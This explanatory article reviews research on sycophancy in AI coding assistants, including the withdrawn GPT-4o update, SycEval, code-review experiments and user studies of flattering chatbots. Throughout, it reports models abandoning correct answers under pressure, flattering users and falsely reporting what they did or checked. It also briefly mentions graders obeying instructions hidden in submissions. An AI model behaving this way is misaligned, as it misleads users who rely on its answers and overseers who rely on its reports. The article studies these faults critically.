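The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, which cover coding, mathematics, chat and personality. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, comparing the responses of users who received the new model with those of other users. Those who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

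The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If users prefer agreeable answers, a more sycophantic model does better on both. Ordinary coding benchmarks can also miss sycophancy, since they don't test how the model responds to a user who is wrong.

Four days after it began withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems of personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. Its account covers ChatGPT in general and includes no figure for how the update affected programming answers.

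### "You're absolutely right!"

Developers who use coding agents have complained about a more trivial symptom. One objected in a bug report about version 1.0.51 of Claude Code that the agent kept writing "You're absolutely right!" whether or not the user had said anything correct. A second-hand summary, *Claude says "You're absolutely right!" about everything*, reports that one user received this reply after typing only "Yes please." Cursor users made the same complaint in their forum.

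According to the summary, the phrase comes from raters' preference for agreeable answers. The calculation above makes this plausible, but the complaint alone isn't enough to establish it. The phrase might equally have come from the example answers a model learns from before preference training.

"Yes please" makes no claim, so the agent's reply to it can't be false agreement. The reply was an empty stock phrase, like "no problem" from a shop assistant. To tell whether the phrase is related to accuracy, someone would have to compare how often the agent uses it when users are right and when they are wrong.

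Suppose users are right in 70% of their messages. If the agent opens 90% of its replies with the phrase, whether or not the user is right, users who see it are still right 70% of the time, so they learn nothing from it. If the agent instead used the phrase in reply to 90% of correct messages and 30% of incorrect ones, users who saw it would be right 87.5% of the time. The complaints suggest that actual use was closer to the first case, but they don't include the rates.

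The phrase also doesn't show that the rest of the answer is wrong. An agent can open with it and then fix the bug, while an agent that never uses it can still write `rows = rows.sort()` because the user insisted.

Agreeing in the first sentence might make the rest of the reply worse. Anthropic describes a similar effect in its work on user wellbeing, where a model treats earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. When Anthropic had newer models continue conversations in which older models had sometimes responded badly, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. These tests didn't involve programming, and they used whole conversations rather than a single opening phrase. It is an open question whether "You're absolutely right!" has any such effect on code.

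### Helpful and harmful changes of answer

An assistant is right to give way to a user when its first answer was wrong, so SycEval, a Stanford University study, distinguishes two kinds of change. When a user contradicts the model, replacing a wrong answer with a correct one is "progressive" sycophancy, and replacing a correct answer with a wrong one is "regressive" sycophancy. The study used questions in mathematics and medicine, not programming, and tested models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

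*How Sycophancy Shapes the Reliability of Large Language Models*, a United Nations University article, summarises the results. Helpful changes made up 43.52% of responses and harmful ones 14.66%. The three models had similar combined rates, from 56.71% for GPT-4o to 62.47% for Gemini.

UNU concludes that models are more likely to correct themselves than to abandon a correct answer. The two percentages don't establish this, because they also depend on how many of the original answers were right or wrong. If both are shares of the same responses, as the overall figure of 58.19% suggests, then at least 43.52% of the original answers were wrong and at most 56.48% were right. The models therefore abandoned at least 14.66/56.48, or about 26%, of their correct answers.

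Even a correction can be sycophantic, because an assistant that accepts every challenge will fix all the mistakes that users correctly point out, without checking any of them. A programmer who sees it switch to the right answer has learned little about whether it will resist the next wrong suggestion.

Simple contradictions from users led to the most helpful changes in the models' answers, while challenges that cited a source led to the most harmful ones. A programmer who mistakenly tells an assistant that "the official documentation says that `sort()` returns the list" may therefore be particularly likely to get a wrong answer. Once a model had changed its answer to agree with the user, it kept agreeing in 78.5% of cases, so an early wrong guess can affect much of a debugging session.

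### Tests on code and current models

Few studies directly test sycophancy in programming help. Most research on sycophancy concerns answers in natural language, as *Your Wish Is My Commit* notes. *LLMs in Coding and their Impact on the Commercial Software Engineering Landscape* (2025) urges development teams to test for excessive agreement and include measures of "truth-over-politeness" in their evaluations.

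*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) provides the clearest result on code. A code smell is a sign of poor design, such as a class that does too many jobs. The researchers asked models whether pieces of code had code smells and used misleading prompts to push the models towards an answer. In the worst case, the models changed their verdict on 72% of the code, although the code was the same. Rates of agreement with the misleading suggestion exceeded 90%.

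The researchers conclude that the bias towards the user's suggestion is systematic. Some changed verdicts could be random, since a model may answer differently when someone repeats a question, but random changes wouldn't consistently follow the suggestion. The highest figures shouldn't be taken as typical. Code smells are also partly a matter of judgement, so a model may change its answer about them more easily than about whether a function exists.

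Models that grade code can have a related fault. *Your Wish Is My Commit* reports that a study called The Compliance Paradox found that graders tuned to be helpful may follow instructions hidden in a submission instead of judging the code. Following hidden instructions is different from deferring to a user's opinion, but in both cases the model's verdict doesn't depend on the code.

Developers' own reports on the newest models don't fill the gap. The seven main safety points that open OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't mention sycophancy. The card includes a test of "coding deception", which measures how often a model falsely reports what it did or checked. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the model needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem 77.8% of the time, compared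 with 1.6% for Astra.

Those are large improvements in honesty about the model's own work, but neither test measures sycophancy, because neither checks whether the model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. A model could truthfully report that it had made the change the user asked for without mentioning that the change was a bad idea.

Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model had the best overall scores of any so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also describes tests inside Claude Code, including whether the model refuses malicious requests and whether it follows malicious instructions planted by others. Agreeing with an honest but mistaken programmer is a different problem, and none of these headline results shows how often the model accepts a programmer's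 false claims about code or gives excessive praise.

### Changed training

After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it would refine its main training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a listing on a benchmark results site, shows a later improvement. In preliminary tests with live users, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5's main model among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are relative changes, so we can't tell from them how common sycophancy still was. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The figures also cover all kinds of ordinary use, not specifically programming.

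In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also reported a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, its term for those that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This suggests that training can reduce sycophancy considerably, but may push the assistant too far the other way.

### Instructions against flattery

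Users can give a model standing instructions, and many coding agents read a file of these at the start of a session. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, offers sample rules for such a file. One forbids phrases like "Great idea" and "You're right that...". Others require the agent to consider at least one alternative before carrying out the user's plan, to explain trade-offs, and to list which tests passed and which failed.

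The ban on phrases is the easiest to check and probably the least useful, because an agent can obey it and still accept a false claim. Requiring an alternative is more promising for the slow search for duplicates, where the agent failed to mention a better method. But when the user's plan is already the obvious one, the agent may waste time inventing an alternative.

The blog post also cites the Silicon Mirror, a system by Shah that combines such instructions with a model that criticises a draft before the user sees it. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate of sycophancy fell from 9.6% (about 42 cases) to 1.4% (about 6) across 437 scenarios designed to provoke it. Because the system also included the critic, the result doesn't show what the instructions would achieve alone. Sonnet 4 is an older model, and the figures are second-hand.

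### Neutral questions

UNU recommends neutral prompts, and one of SycEval's comparisons offers some support for them. In mathematics, the models made harmful changes in 8.13% of cases when the user's wrong claim came with the question, and in 3.54% when it came after the model had answered. A programmer with a theory about a bug, such as "I'm sure it's a renaming problem", may therefore do better to ask for the assistant's explanation before sharing the theory. The first message still needs facts such as the error message, the library version and the code.

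Some questions need rewording because they contain the user's guess. Instead of "What did version 3 rename this function to?", the user can ask "Does version 3 have a function that removes duplicates, and if not, how would you do it?" To invite criticism in a code review, the user can ask "Is there any input that makes this function fail?" instead of "This looks fine, right?"

Asking "What is wrong with this code?" isn't neutral either, since it assumes the code has a fault. When Wang-Lin and colleagues repeatedly asked small models to find and fix bugs, the models broke many programs that had been correct. It is better to ask whether anything needs changing, and to ask for evidence from the code either way. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* likewise proposes prompts that make the model reason from evidence.

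### Could an assistant become too stubborn?

An assistant trained to resist pressure may also reject valid corrections. Programmers often know things the assistant doesn't, such as which version they have installed or what happened when they ran the code. The assistant would have been less sycophantic but still wrong if it had insisted that `merge_duplicates` existed after seeing the error.

An invented example shows how this could make a model worse while its sycophancy score improves. Suppose users challenge 100 answers and are right in 70 cases. The original assistant accepts 90% of the valid challenges and 60% of the invalid ones, so it corrects 63 wrong answers and keeps 12 correct ones, for a total of 75 correct answers. After training, it accepts only 60% of the valid challenges and 20% of the invalid ones. The number of correct answers it abandons falls by two-thirds, from 18 to 6,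 but it now corrects only 42 wrong answers and keeps 24 correct ones, for a total of 66.

If users were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, the same training would raise the total from 55 to 74. So the right amount of resistance depends on how often users are right, which probably differs between an expert correcting a library call and a beginner guessing at a cause. Ideally, training would make the assistant better at telling good corrections from bad ones, so that it could reject more of the bad ones without also rejecting good ones.

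A test of sycophancy should therefore include users who are right, and report both how often the assistant gives up correct answers and how often it keeps wrong ones. Anthropic's finding on discouraging replies suggests that overcorrection can happen, but it concerns tone, which doesn't determine whether an assistant accepts a valid correction.

In programming, running code can often settle the disagreement. Running `print([3, 1, 2].sort())` prints `None`, which shows that the assistant was right about `sort()`. An agent that can run code could do this before it replies to the challenge. Design questions rarely have such a quick check, so the programmer has to examine the assistant's reasons and whether they refer to anything in the code.

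## What happens to people who follow such answers?

A machine-learning model that runs without errors but predicts badly is, like a design question, hard to check quickly. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two such models to debug. Each student debugged one with a chatbot that confirmed mistaken beliefs and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. Most had taken or were taking an introductory machine-learning course, but on average they answered only about three of five basic questions correctly.

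### How the two chatbots worked

One model predicted whether a person had a high income, and the other whether a wine was high quality. The researchers planted four faults in each. The income data, for example, contained ten low earners for every high earner. The income model also had no limit on its complexity, so it overfitted, meaning that it fitted the quirks of its training data and did badly on new cases. The inputs in the wine data were on very different scales, which that type of model handles poorly.

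Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 in two steps. First, the model read the student's message together with notes on the real faults and on common wrong theories, and listed what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand. One list described a student who thought overfitting was unlikely because the data had only six features (input columns) and over 23,000 rows. The model then answered the student using the list, the code and the conversation, but not the notes.

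In the second step, the sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, offer solutions that matched them, and never hint at a better answer. The corrective chatbot had no such instructions, and GPT-4.1 corrected the misconceptions when given only the list of them.

The researchers tested the chatbots on 80 questions that contained a mistaken belief and 80 open questions, and GPT-4o compared the answers blind. On the mistaken questions, it rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating 90% of the time and the corrective one more accurate 68% of the time. On the open questions, it found no significant difference in validation or accuracy. The two chatbots also scored almost the same on computer science exam questions, so the instructions had not simply made one less capable. However, a human expert who compared a small sample found the sycophantic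 chatbot more validating on many open questions, which suggests that the two differed somewhat even when the student was not wrong.

### Worse results, similar ratings

Before using each chatbot, students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the model and rated 12 statements about it, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the model before rating the statements again.

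The researchers scored each model on data that the students had not seen. Accuracy would be a misleading score for the income task, because a model that calls everyone a low earner is right about 91% of the time. They used the F1 score instead. It combines precision *P*, the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners, with recall *R*, the share of high earners that the model finds:

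F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

A model that finds no high earners scores 0. To compare the two tasks, the researchers converted each score to a relative improvement:

Relative improvement = (student's F1 − starting F1)/(best F1 − starting F1)

A score of 0% means no progress, 100% means matching the researchers' own repair, and a negative score means the student made the model worse. Students averaged 4.8% with the sycophantic chatbot and 49.3% with the corrective one (*p* = .003). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the test statistic, is roughly 17 to 72 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than the 44.5-point gap between the averages. Scores with the sycophantic chatbot varied so widely that some students almost certainly made their model worse.

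The students brought mistaken theories to both chatbots at similar rates and followed their advice about equally often, but the sycophantic chatbot led to far more over-reliance. The researchers counted a stretch of work as over-reliance if the student made a wrong change to the code because the chatbot had recommended it. Over-reliance made up 47.4% of the work with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the corrective one.

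Students' initially wrong beliefs improved significantly after they used the corrective chatbot, but not after they used the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot significantly changed beliefs that were already correct.

Students nevertheless rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternatives and keeping them engaged, and thought their model had improved more with it. But when the researchers asked how the chatbots differed, only 7 of the 24 students described anything like sycophancy. Another 5 mentioned formatting, tone or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no differences. Some blamed themselves, including P13, who thought the poor result with the sycophantic chatbot came from asking uninformed questions.

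### Two students, P5 and P23

P5 began the wine task by asking the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a mistaken theory. The chatbot confirmed the theory and supplied code that had nothing to do with the real faults. P5 took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more messages trying and failing to get the code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," P5 said afterwards.

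That code had errors P5 could fix, but fixing them could not have helped, because the code addressed the wrong problem. P5 was also one of the seven students who later described the difference between the chatbots. It is evidently easier to recognise sycophancy in an interview, with both chatbots to compare, than to act on it during the task.

P23 made the opposite mistake while working on the income model with the corrective chatbot. P23 believed that the model could not be overfitting because it had only six features. The chatbot correctly said that it was overfitting and suggested changes to the code. P23 rejected the warning, did not make the changes, and later rated the chatbot low on reliability because it had insisted on overfitting. This is under-reliance, and it shows that a correct answer doesn't help if the user trusts a wrong theory more than the assistant.

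### How much the experiment can show

The students came from one university, were aged 20 to 23, and worked with each chatbot for only about 15 minutes. More of them might have noticed the sycophancy over several weeks. The sample was just large enough to detect a medium-sized effect.

The larger problem is that neither chatbot was an ordinary assistant. The sycophantic one was told never to contradict the student, while the corrective one was given a list of misconceptions compiled in a separate step that used the solutions. The gap of about 44 points is therefore between two artificial extremes. No group used an unmodified assistant or worked without any assistant, so the experiment can't show how much harm sycophancy in everyday products does.

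The researchers also urged students to put their own theories to the chatbot. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved alike when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code". The result is therefore less representative of people who ask open questions. The pilot sessions also support the advice to ask for the assistant's explanation before offering one's own, at least when the assistant is sycophantic.

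The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on performance. After using the sycophantic chatbot, students had less confidence in correct answers relative to wrong ones, but the number of statements they judged correctly did not differ significantly between the chatbots (*p* = .62). Correction may have changed how strongly students held their beliefs more often than it reversed them. In a separate test in the appendix, more wrong beliefs became neutral or correct with the corrective chatbot (*p* = .005), but the test treated 576 answers from 24 people as independent, which overstates the certainty.

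The over-reliance figures also depend on judgement. The first author designed the chatbots, observed the students and led the labelling of their work, and so knew what result to expect. A second person gave similar labels to a sample of the work. The F1 scores, which don't depend on anyone's judgement, support the same conclusion.

### Leading the assistant, or being led by it

A smaller study suggests that ordinary chatbots can cause some of the same problems. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) watched eight students use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini with no added instructions, to debug a similar income model with three planted faults. Every student fixed or tried to fix at least one fault. The faulty model started with an F1 score of 0.16, and the students' final scores ranged from 0 to 0.28, so at least one student made the model much worse.

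The researchers classified each message by whether the student was leading the work or being led. A student was leading if, for example, they had already formed a theory and asked about the most important settings for their type of model. A student who asked "What is wrong with this code?" without knowing where to start was being led. Four of the five highest scorers led in at least half of their messages.

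Taking the lead did not protect a student whose theory was wrong. One student asked for code to put all the features on the same scale, which this type of model doesn't need. ChatGPT wrote the code, and the student did unnecessary work as a result. Like the assistant that parallelised a slow search for duplicates, ChatGPT did what the user asked without challenging the poor idea. The researchers found that it failed to correct mistaken assumptions firmly, but they saw no extravagant flattery.

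When students let ChatGPT lead, it sometimes responded to a broad question with more than ten possible fixes, and they struggled to pick out the useful ones in the time they had. These students were more likely to rely on ChatGPT too much, while students who took the lead themselves were more likely to rely on it too little.

This complicates the advice to ask open questions, because a novice still has to choose among the answers. Asking for the two or three most likely causes and a way to test each may help, since it gives the user a shorter list and a basis for choosing, but the study did not test this.

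The students' scores on a short knowledge quiz were closely related to their final F1 scores (*r* = .93), but their ratings of their own experience were not. The quiz correlation is based on eight students, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about .65 to .99. The study also cannot separate the effect of leading from the effect of knowledge, because students who knew more were better equipped to lead.

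### When all the evidence fits the theory

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied a related problem with many more people: 557 participants tried to work out a hidden rule for sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. Debugging can involve the same search for a general cause from a few cases, although this task was not programming.

Participants tried to work out the rule behind a set of three numbers, which was that all three were even. Each participant stated a theory, rated how likely it was to be correct, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. After two new sets, the participant gave a final theory and rating. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might receive 8-10-12, which fits that guess, or 2-8-14, which contradicts it. Both sets follow the true rule, so the chatbot could give either one without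 saying anything false.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule, % | Average change in confidence, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that obeyed the rule | 29.5 | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's theory | 14.1 | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's theory | 8.4 | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on how to choose | 5.9 | +5.4 |

People who received random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used the chatbot with its default behaviour. They also became much less confident, which was appropriate for the majority who still had the wrong rule. In a fifth condition, the chatbot was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically, and 11.8% found the rule.

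Batista and Griffiths explain the result without assuming that users are biased. Suppose the game uses only the ten even numbers from 2 to 20, and a user thinks two rules are equally likely. Under the broad rule, any three even numbers are allowed, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sets. Under the narrow rule, each number must also be two more than the last, which gives only eight. If the chatbot picks at random from the sets that the true rule allows, the chance of 8-10-12 is 1/8 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. Bayes' rule then gives

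New odds = old odds × (1/8)/(1/1,000) = 1 × 125

A user who reasons this way becomes more than 99% sure of the narrow rule after one set. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because the user had mentioned the narrow rule, it would have offered the same set whichever rule was true. The set is then no evidence for either rule, and the odds should stay at 1. The user calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose the set independently of the user's theory.

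Batista and Griffiths show what this does to a large group of such users. If *P*(*h*) is the average belief in a theory *h* before the chatbot replies, then the average afterwards is

E[*P*(*h* | new data)] = *P*(*h*)

The group as a whole gets no closer to the truth, while individual users become surer of whatever theory they happened to start with.

In debugging, the same thing happens when someone tests only the cause they already suspect. Suppose a program crashes on any record with an empty field. A programmer first sees it crash on an empty date, so she thinks dates are the cause and asks an assistant for more records with empty dates. All of them crash, and each crash seems to support her theory. If the assistant instead suggested a record with a valid date and some other field empty, one run would expose her mistake.

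Looking for cases that fit a theory can be efficient when the thing being sought is rare, and a programmer who correctly suspects a date bug will want to reproduce it. The strategy fails when the real cause is broader than the suspected one, because every test of the narrow theory then succeeds. Programmers can run their own tests, whereas participants in the number game had only the examples the chatbot gave them.

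The fivefold difference came from an exploratory comparison. The planned comparison, between numbers that fit the theory and numbers that contradicted it, showed a significant difference in confidence but not in how many people found the rule (*p* = .14). People also dropped out more often with random sets, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% when the sets fit their theory. If the same 16.1% gave no final theory and all are counted as failures, the share who found the rule with random sets would be about 25%, still roughly four times the default.

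The default condition is the most relevant to everyday harm because it used a commercial model that was not instructed to be sycophantic. Its results were similar to those of the chatbot told to confirm each theory. The model may have treated a stated theory as a request for examples of it, rather than trying to please the user, but the effect on the user would be the same.

### Insecure code and false confidence

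Sycophancy can strengthen a user's existing mistaken belief. An assistant can also create a new one by supplying code that works and looks safe. In the best-known experiment on this, which is now old, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*) gave security-related programming tasks to 47 people, mostly students. An assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, was available to 33 of them but not to the other 14. Both groups could search the web.

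| Task | Secure answers with the assistant, % | Secure answers without it, % |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message (Python) | 21 | 43 |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3 | 21 |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12 | 29 |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36 | 50 |
| Convert a number to text (C) | 21 | 14 |

In the folder task, one participant asked for a function that opens a file, then asked the assistant to block files outside `/safedir`. The assistant added a check that the path began with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. The function would have worked in any ordinary test, but a path such as `/safedir/../secrets` passes the check and still leads outside the folder, because `..` means "go up one level".

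On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among those who wrote insecure encryption code, people with the assistant gave an average rating of 3.5 for confidence that their code was secure, compared with 2.0 for people without it. People whose answers were secure tended to trust the assistant less. But they rated their trust after the tasks, so finding a flaw may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust making them more careful.

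The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Each person in the comparison group accounts for about 7 percentage points in the table. Some differences on individual tasks were significant, but when Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's overall effect on security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .056).

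Later studies have not consistently found the same harm. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reviews two other early experiments. In one, by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students wrote C code, and those with a Codex assistant produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without it. In the other, Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into code editors, made solutions to a harder problem more secure and had no significant effect on solutions to an easier one.

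Mousavi and colleagues then tested 44 professional Java developers, each of whom did one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read Gmail accounts with their users' permission. The researchers told everyone that they would assess security. On the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot wrote working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62.

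None of the code was fully secure in either condition. In the connection task, for example, every solution failed to check that the server's certificate matched its address, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. Copilot did not significantly change how often any of the faults occurred. But because everyone failed some of the checks, the study had little chance of finding that Copilot made the code less secure.

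Few developers knew that their code was insecure. They acknowledged it for 3 of the 44 tasks they did with Copilot and 8 of the 44 they did without it. This difference is in the same direction as Perry and colleagues' result, but the numbers are too small to show that Copilot raised developers' confidence. Their high confidence without Copilot suggests that much of the problem is that they don't know what secure code requires.

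Only two developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One of them asked for a security review, received several sound recommendations, and stopped working without acting on them. When the researchers later added a request to review the code against security best practice, Copilot fixed an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases and the missing server check in 42% of cases. It did not address several of the faults in the Gmail task. Asking for a review is worthwhile, but a clean review doesn't show that the code is secure.

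Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 159 developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The developers built part of a web application with user accounts, and the researchers scored each working solution out of five for security. The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini.

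The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but they went in the opposite direction from Perry and colleagues' result. The clearest gain was in password storage. The study could have missed a small effect, and the researchers could not see what the developers had asked Gemini.

Newer models and different tasks probably both contribute to the change since 2022, and these experiments can't separate their effects. AI-written code can still be insecure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving code from language models, describes a benchmark in which most of the working solutions by coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. A user who assumes that working code is secure would accept the insecure ones too.

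### Novices and experts

None of these experiments gave novices and experts the same sycophantic assistant, so the effect of expertise can only be inferred from indirect comparisons. In Perry and colleagues' study, people without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's outputs into their answers on the database task, compared with 6.7% for people with it. The rates were 22.4% and 9.2% on the encryption task, but about equal on the signing task, at 15.0% and 16.7%, so people with some security experience were not always more selective.

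General programming experience made a modest difference in Jost and colleagues' study. About five more years of experience (one standard deviation) raised the odds of passing a security check by 23%. (The figure 43% also appears in their text, but 23% matches their table of results.) Experienced developers said they treated Gemini's code as a starting point and checked it against what they knew.

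In Mousavi and colleagues' study of professionals, those with more experience tended to produce more working code on the Gmail task, but developers of every background wrote insecure code. The two participants who deliberately asked about security both rated their security knowledge as high. But in Bappy and colleagues' study, knowing about a vulnerability didn't make engineers mention it in their first prompts.

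Experience with chatbots may matter separately from knowledge of the subject. In the two-chatbot experiment, Bo and colleagues estimated that sycophancy lowered the score for beliefs by about 22 points among students who used chatbots less often, but by only about 4 among frequent users. But their statistical model had no separate term for how often students used chatbots, so it can't show whether frequent users resisted sycophancy or did better with both chatbots. Neither frequent use nor knowledge of machine learning predicted who would notice the difference between the two chatbots.

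Knowing less can be an advantage when the assistant's advice is better than the user's own ideas. In Jost and colleagues' study, developers with paid Gemini averaged 2.68 points if they had no security experience and 2.00 if they did. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same. The researchers suggest that less experienced people may have relied more on Gemini or asked it more directly about security. Security experience had no significant effect overall, and these subgroups had only 19 and 31 people. If the pattern is real, some of the experienced developers may have rejected advice that would have helped, as P23 did.

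## How do confident tone, flattery and repeated errors change trust?

Bo and colleagues' two chatbots had very different effects on students' work, but the students rated them equally reliable. This is the only experiment here that compares trust in a flattering and a corrective assistant on a programming task. The other experiments on flattery used trivia questions, personal conflicts, driverless cars and public policy, and their results conflict on whether flattery raises or lowers trust.

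### A chatbot that always agreed

The clearest evidence that flattery lowers trust comes from *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024). In the experiment, 100 participants recruited online in four English-speaking countries answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a custom version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Participants gave a first answer, consulted the chatbot, and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could skip it for the other two, and they could not look anything up elsewhere.

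Carro counted participants as trusting the chatbot on a question if they consulted it and then gave its answer as their own. Of the 50 people using standard ChatGPT, 47 did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 using the sycophantic version. The paper describes this as trusting the model 94% and 58% "of the time", but these are shares of participants. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 21 to 51 percentage points, so the effect is large even at the low end.

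This measure of trust works poorly for a chatbot that always agrees, because someone who guesses June, reads that June is correct and sticks with June counts as having followed the chatbot, even if they gave its reply no weight. The drop therefore probably reflects people who stopped asking the chatbot more than people who rejected its answers. In Carro's study, 16 of the participants who used the sycophantic version and never learned the correct answers followed it on all three questions. Yet 15 of those 16 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them.

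Participants also filled in an eight-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. Average trust fell among those who used the sycophantic version, by less than one point out of five on every item, and rose among those who used standard ChatGPT.

The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as flattery, because standard ChatGPT could correct a wrong guess and the custom sycophantic version could not. People may have trusted standard ChatGPT more because it was more accurate. Carro also deliberately made the agreement extreme, so the experiment can't separate the effects of tone and content. The study excluded another 70 participants, some because the sycophantic version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Only the sycophantic group could lose people for that reason, so the two groups may not have remained comparable.

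### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in three experiments with 2,405 people. In studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post about a conflict, such as a dispute over household chores. Other Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took the writer's side or did not. In study 3, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

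The table shows how much higher people rated the sycophantic replies. Performance trust is the belief that an adviser is capable and dependable, and moral trust is the belief that it has integrity. Both use a 0 to 7 scale, and the other two ratings use a 1 to 7 scale. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Rating | Study 2a, imagined conflict (804 people) | Study 2b, imagined conflict (801 people) | Study 3, real conflict (800 people) |
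|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Performance trust | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Moral trust | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Willingness to return | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

(An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), leaves out study 2b and calls study 2a "Study 2".)

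In studies 2a and 3, sycophantic replies modestly increased trust, by 6% to 9%, and willingness to return, by 13%. They had a larger effect on how people judged their own behaviour. In study 3, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

None of these experiments included a neutral model. The sycophantic model's replies endorsed the user's actions and the other model's replies condemned them, so some of the difference in trust may come from users distrusting the critical model rather than trusting the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often read neutral replies as approval, which would make a neutral condition hard to interpret. Still, programmers rarely have to choose between an assistant that always defends their decisions and one that always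 attacks them.

### Agreement with and without praise

Adopting a user's opinion and praising the user are separate behaviors, and *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) varied them independently. In the study, 224 American adults chatted about driverless cars with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the user's opinion. It then either argued only for the user's side or kept presenting both sides, in a tone that was either neutral or full of praise. The instructions for the praising version included the sample phrase "You're absolutely right!", which also annoyed users of Claude Code and Cursor.

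Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Adopts the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the praising chatbot seem 0.48 points less authentic and the neutral chatbot 0.38 points more authentic. The difference between these effects is statistically significant but small (*p* = .033, partial eta squared = .02), accounting for about 2% of the variation that other factors leave unexplained.

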